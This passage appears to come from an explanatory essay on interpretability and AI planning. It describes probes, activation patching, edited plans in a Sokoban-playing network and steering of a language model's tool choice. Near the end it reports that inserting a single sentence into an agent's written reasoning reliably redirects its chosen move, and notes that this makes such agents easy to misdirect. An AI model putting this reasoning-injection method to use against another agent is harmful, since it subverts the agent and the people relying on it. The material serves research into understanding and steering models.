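To look for internal states, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from the values a network computes while processing a text. One probe took these values and a square's coordinates, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A second predicted the agent's next moves.

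| What the probe predicted | Before the model reasoned | After it reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75 percent correct | 60 percent correct |
| Next move | 41.5 percent correct | 66.5 percent correct |

Guessing would get the next move right 25 percent of the time and the next five moves all right 0.1 percent of the time. Before the model reasoned, the best probe got all five right in 7.3 percent of cases. The probe often labeled several neighboring squares as the goal, but its best single guess was on average less than two steps from the goal's true location, even on the largest grids. As the model reasoned, information about the next move became easier to read and information about the surroundings harder.

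The decoded maps also explained some of the agent's mistakes. About 58 percent of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate, though some of these must be coincidences, since two of the four directions are often equally good. Overall, about 87 percent of the agent's moves fitted the real grid and 82.5 percent fitted the decoded one, so the model probably contained better information than the probe could extract.

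### Why reading a state is not enough

A state can carry information that the machine never uses. A robot's battery runs down as the robot moves away from its charger, so an engineer could train a probe to estimate that distance from the battery voltage. The estimate might be quite good even if the robot's steering didn't depend on the voltage. A powerful probe can also compute part of the answer itself, from raw information that the network merely passes along.

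The prompt in Arghal and colleagues' experiment includes the position of the goal, G, so the network probably encodes it. A probe that locates G shows that the network encodes a fact about the grid, as a probe that locates a wall would. To find out whether the network also uses G's location to choose its moves, researchers have to apply the last of the five tests described earlier, by changing the internal state that encodes the location and seeing whether the agent heads for the new one.

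Arghal and colleagues looked for an internal state that represents the goal by using *activation patching*, which copies internal values from one run into another. They copied values between paired grids that called for different moves. Replacing the values in a single layer of the network never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while replacing them in all layers at once always did. The all-layer result is weak evidence, because copying every layer just before the answer comes close to copying the answer. The experiment did not isolate a state that represents the goal, perhaps because the information is spread over many layers.

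### Editing a plan in a puzzle-playing network

A clearer result comes from a network that doesn't use language. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban by trial and error. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in planner or model of the game.

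For each square of the board, one probe could read from the network the direction from which the player would next enter the square, or that the player would never enter it. Another could read the direction in which the player would next push a box off the square. Together, these predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths became more accurate when the network had extra time to compute before its first move.

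Bush and colleagues then edited the paths. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

| What the edit redirected | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
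|---|---|---|
| The player's own path | 90 to 99 percent | 28 to 34 percent |
| The path of a box | 56 to 81 percent | 4 to 32 percent |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Random patterns also diverted the network fairly often, so any disturbance is sometimes enough to change its route. But the right patterns worked much better, which is strong evidence that the network uses these states to choose its moves. The network had something like an intention in Bratman's sense, although no programmer had built a place to store one.

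The edits changed the route, but the network still put the boxes on the marked squares, so its purpose stayed the same. This doesn't show whether the network also represents a solved puzzle as its goal. That purpose could be implicit in how training shaped the whole network, just as the destination was implicit in Herbert's rules about doors.

### Changing the numbers or changing the words

Researchers have found similar states in language models, though mostly for short-lived plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that decoding a future word is evidence of planning only if the decoded state also influences the words leading up to it. It credits Lindsey and colleagues with such evidence for rhyming couplets. They found that a model represents a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. When they replaced that representation, both the last word and the words before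 it changed to fit. The state represented an outcome and guided the steps towards it, so it counts as a represented goal, though it lasts for only a line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes states that are merely compatible with a plan from those that cause the later text.

Choices between tools can be easy to edit as well. According to *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), Wu and colleagues could usually change a model's choice of tool by adding the average difference between its internal values for the two tools. The model then wrote its request in the format the new tool required. Each test involved a single choice from a menu, and a choice of tool is closer to a next action than to a goal.

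Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had much less success with longer reasoning in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They again tested GPT-OSS-20B, on a grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately, to see which move it favored at that point. It typically settled on its final choice about halfway through its reasoning.

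Okcu and colleagues then tried to change that choice by editing the network's internal values for the last 12 tokens of reasoning. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern. Even replacing all the values for those tokens in a layer worked in only 20.8 percent. They had chosen this location because a probe there could detect how decided the model was. That location may have been the wrong place to control which move the model made, and they don't conclude that the model ignores the information there.

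Editing the model's written reasoning worked far better. When the researchers added one sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that move every time if it had previously given its favorite a probability below 70 percent, and 62.5 percent of the time even if that probability was 95 percent or more. Adding a neutral sentence changed its choice only 9.6 percent of the time. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different situation, the model usually favored the move that suited that situation over the one that suited its own.

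So an engineer trying to redirect this agent would currently do better to edit its text than its internal values. This sensitivity to text also makes the agent easy to misdirect, because a mistaken sentence in its reasoning can redirect it as effectively as a correct one.
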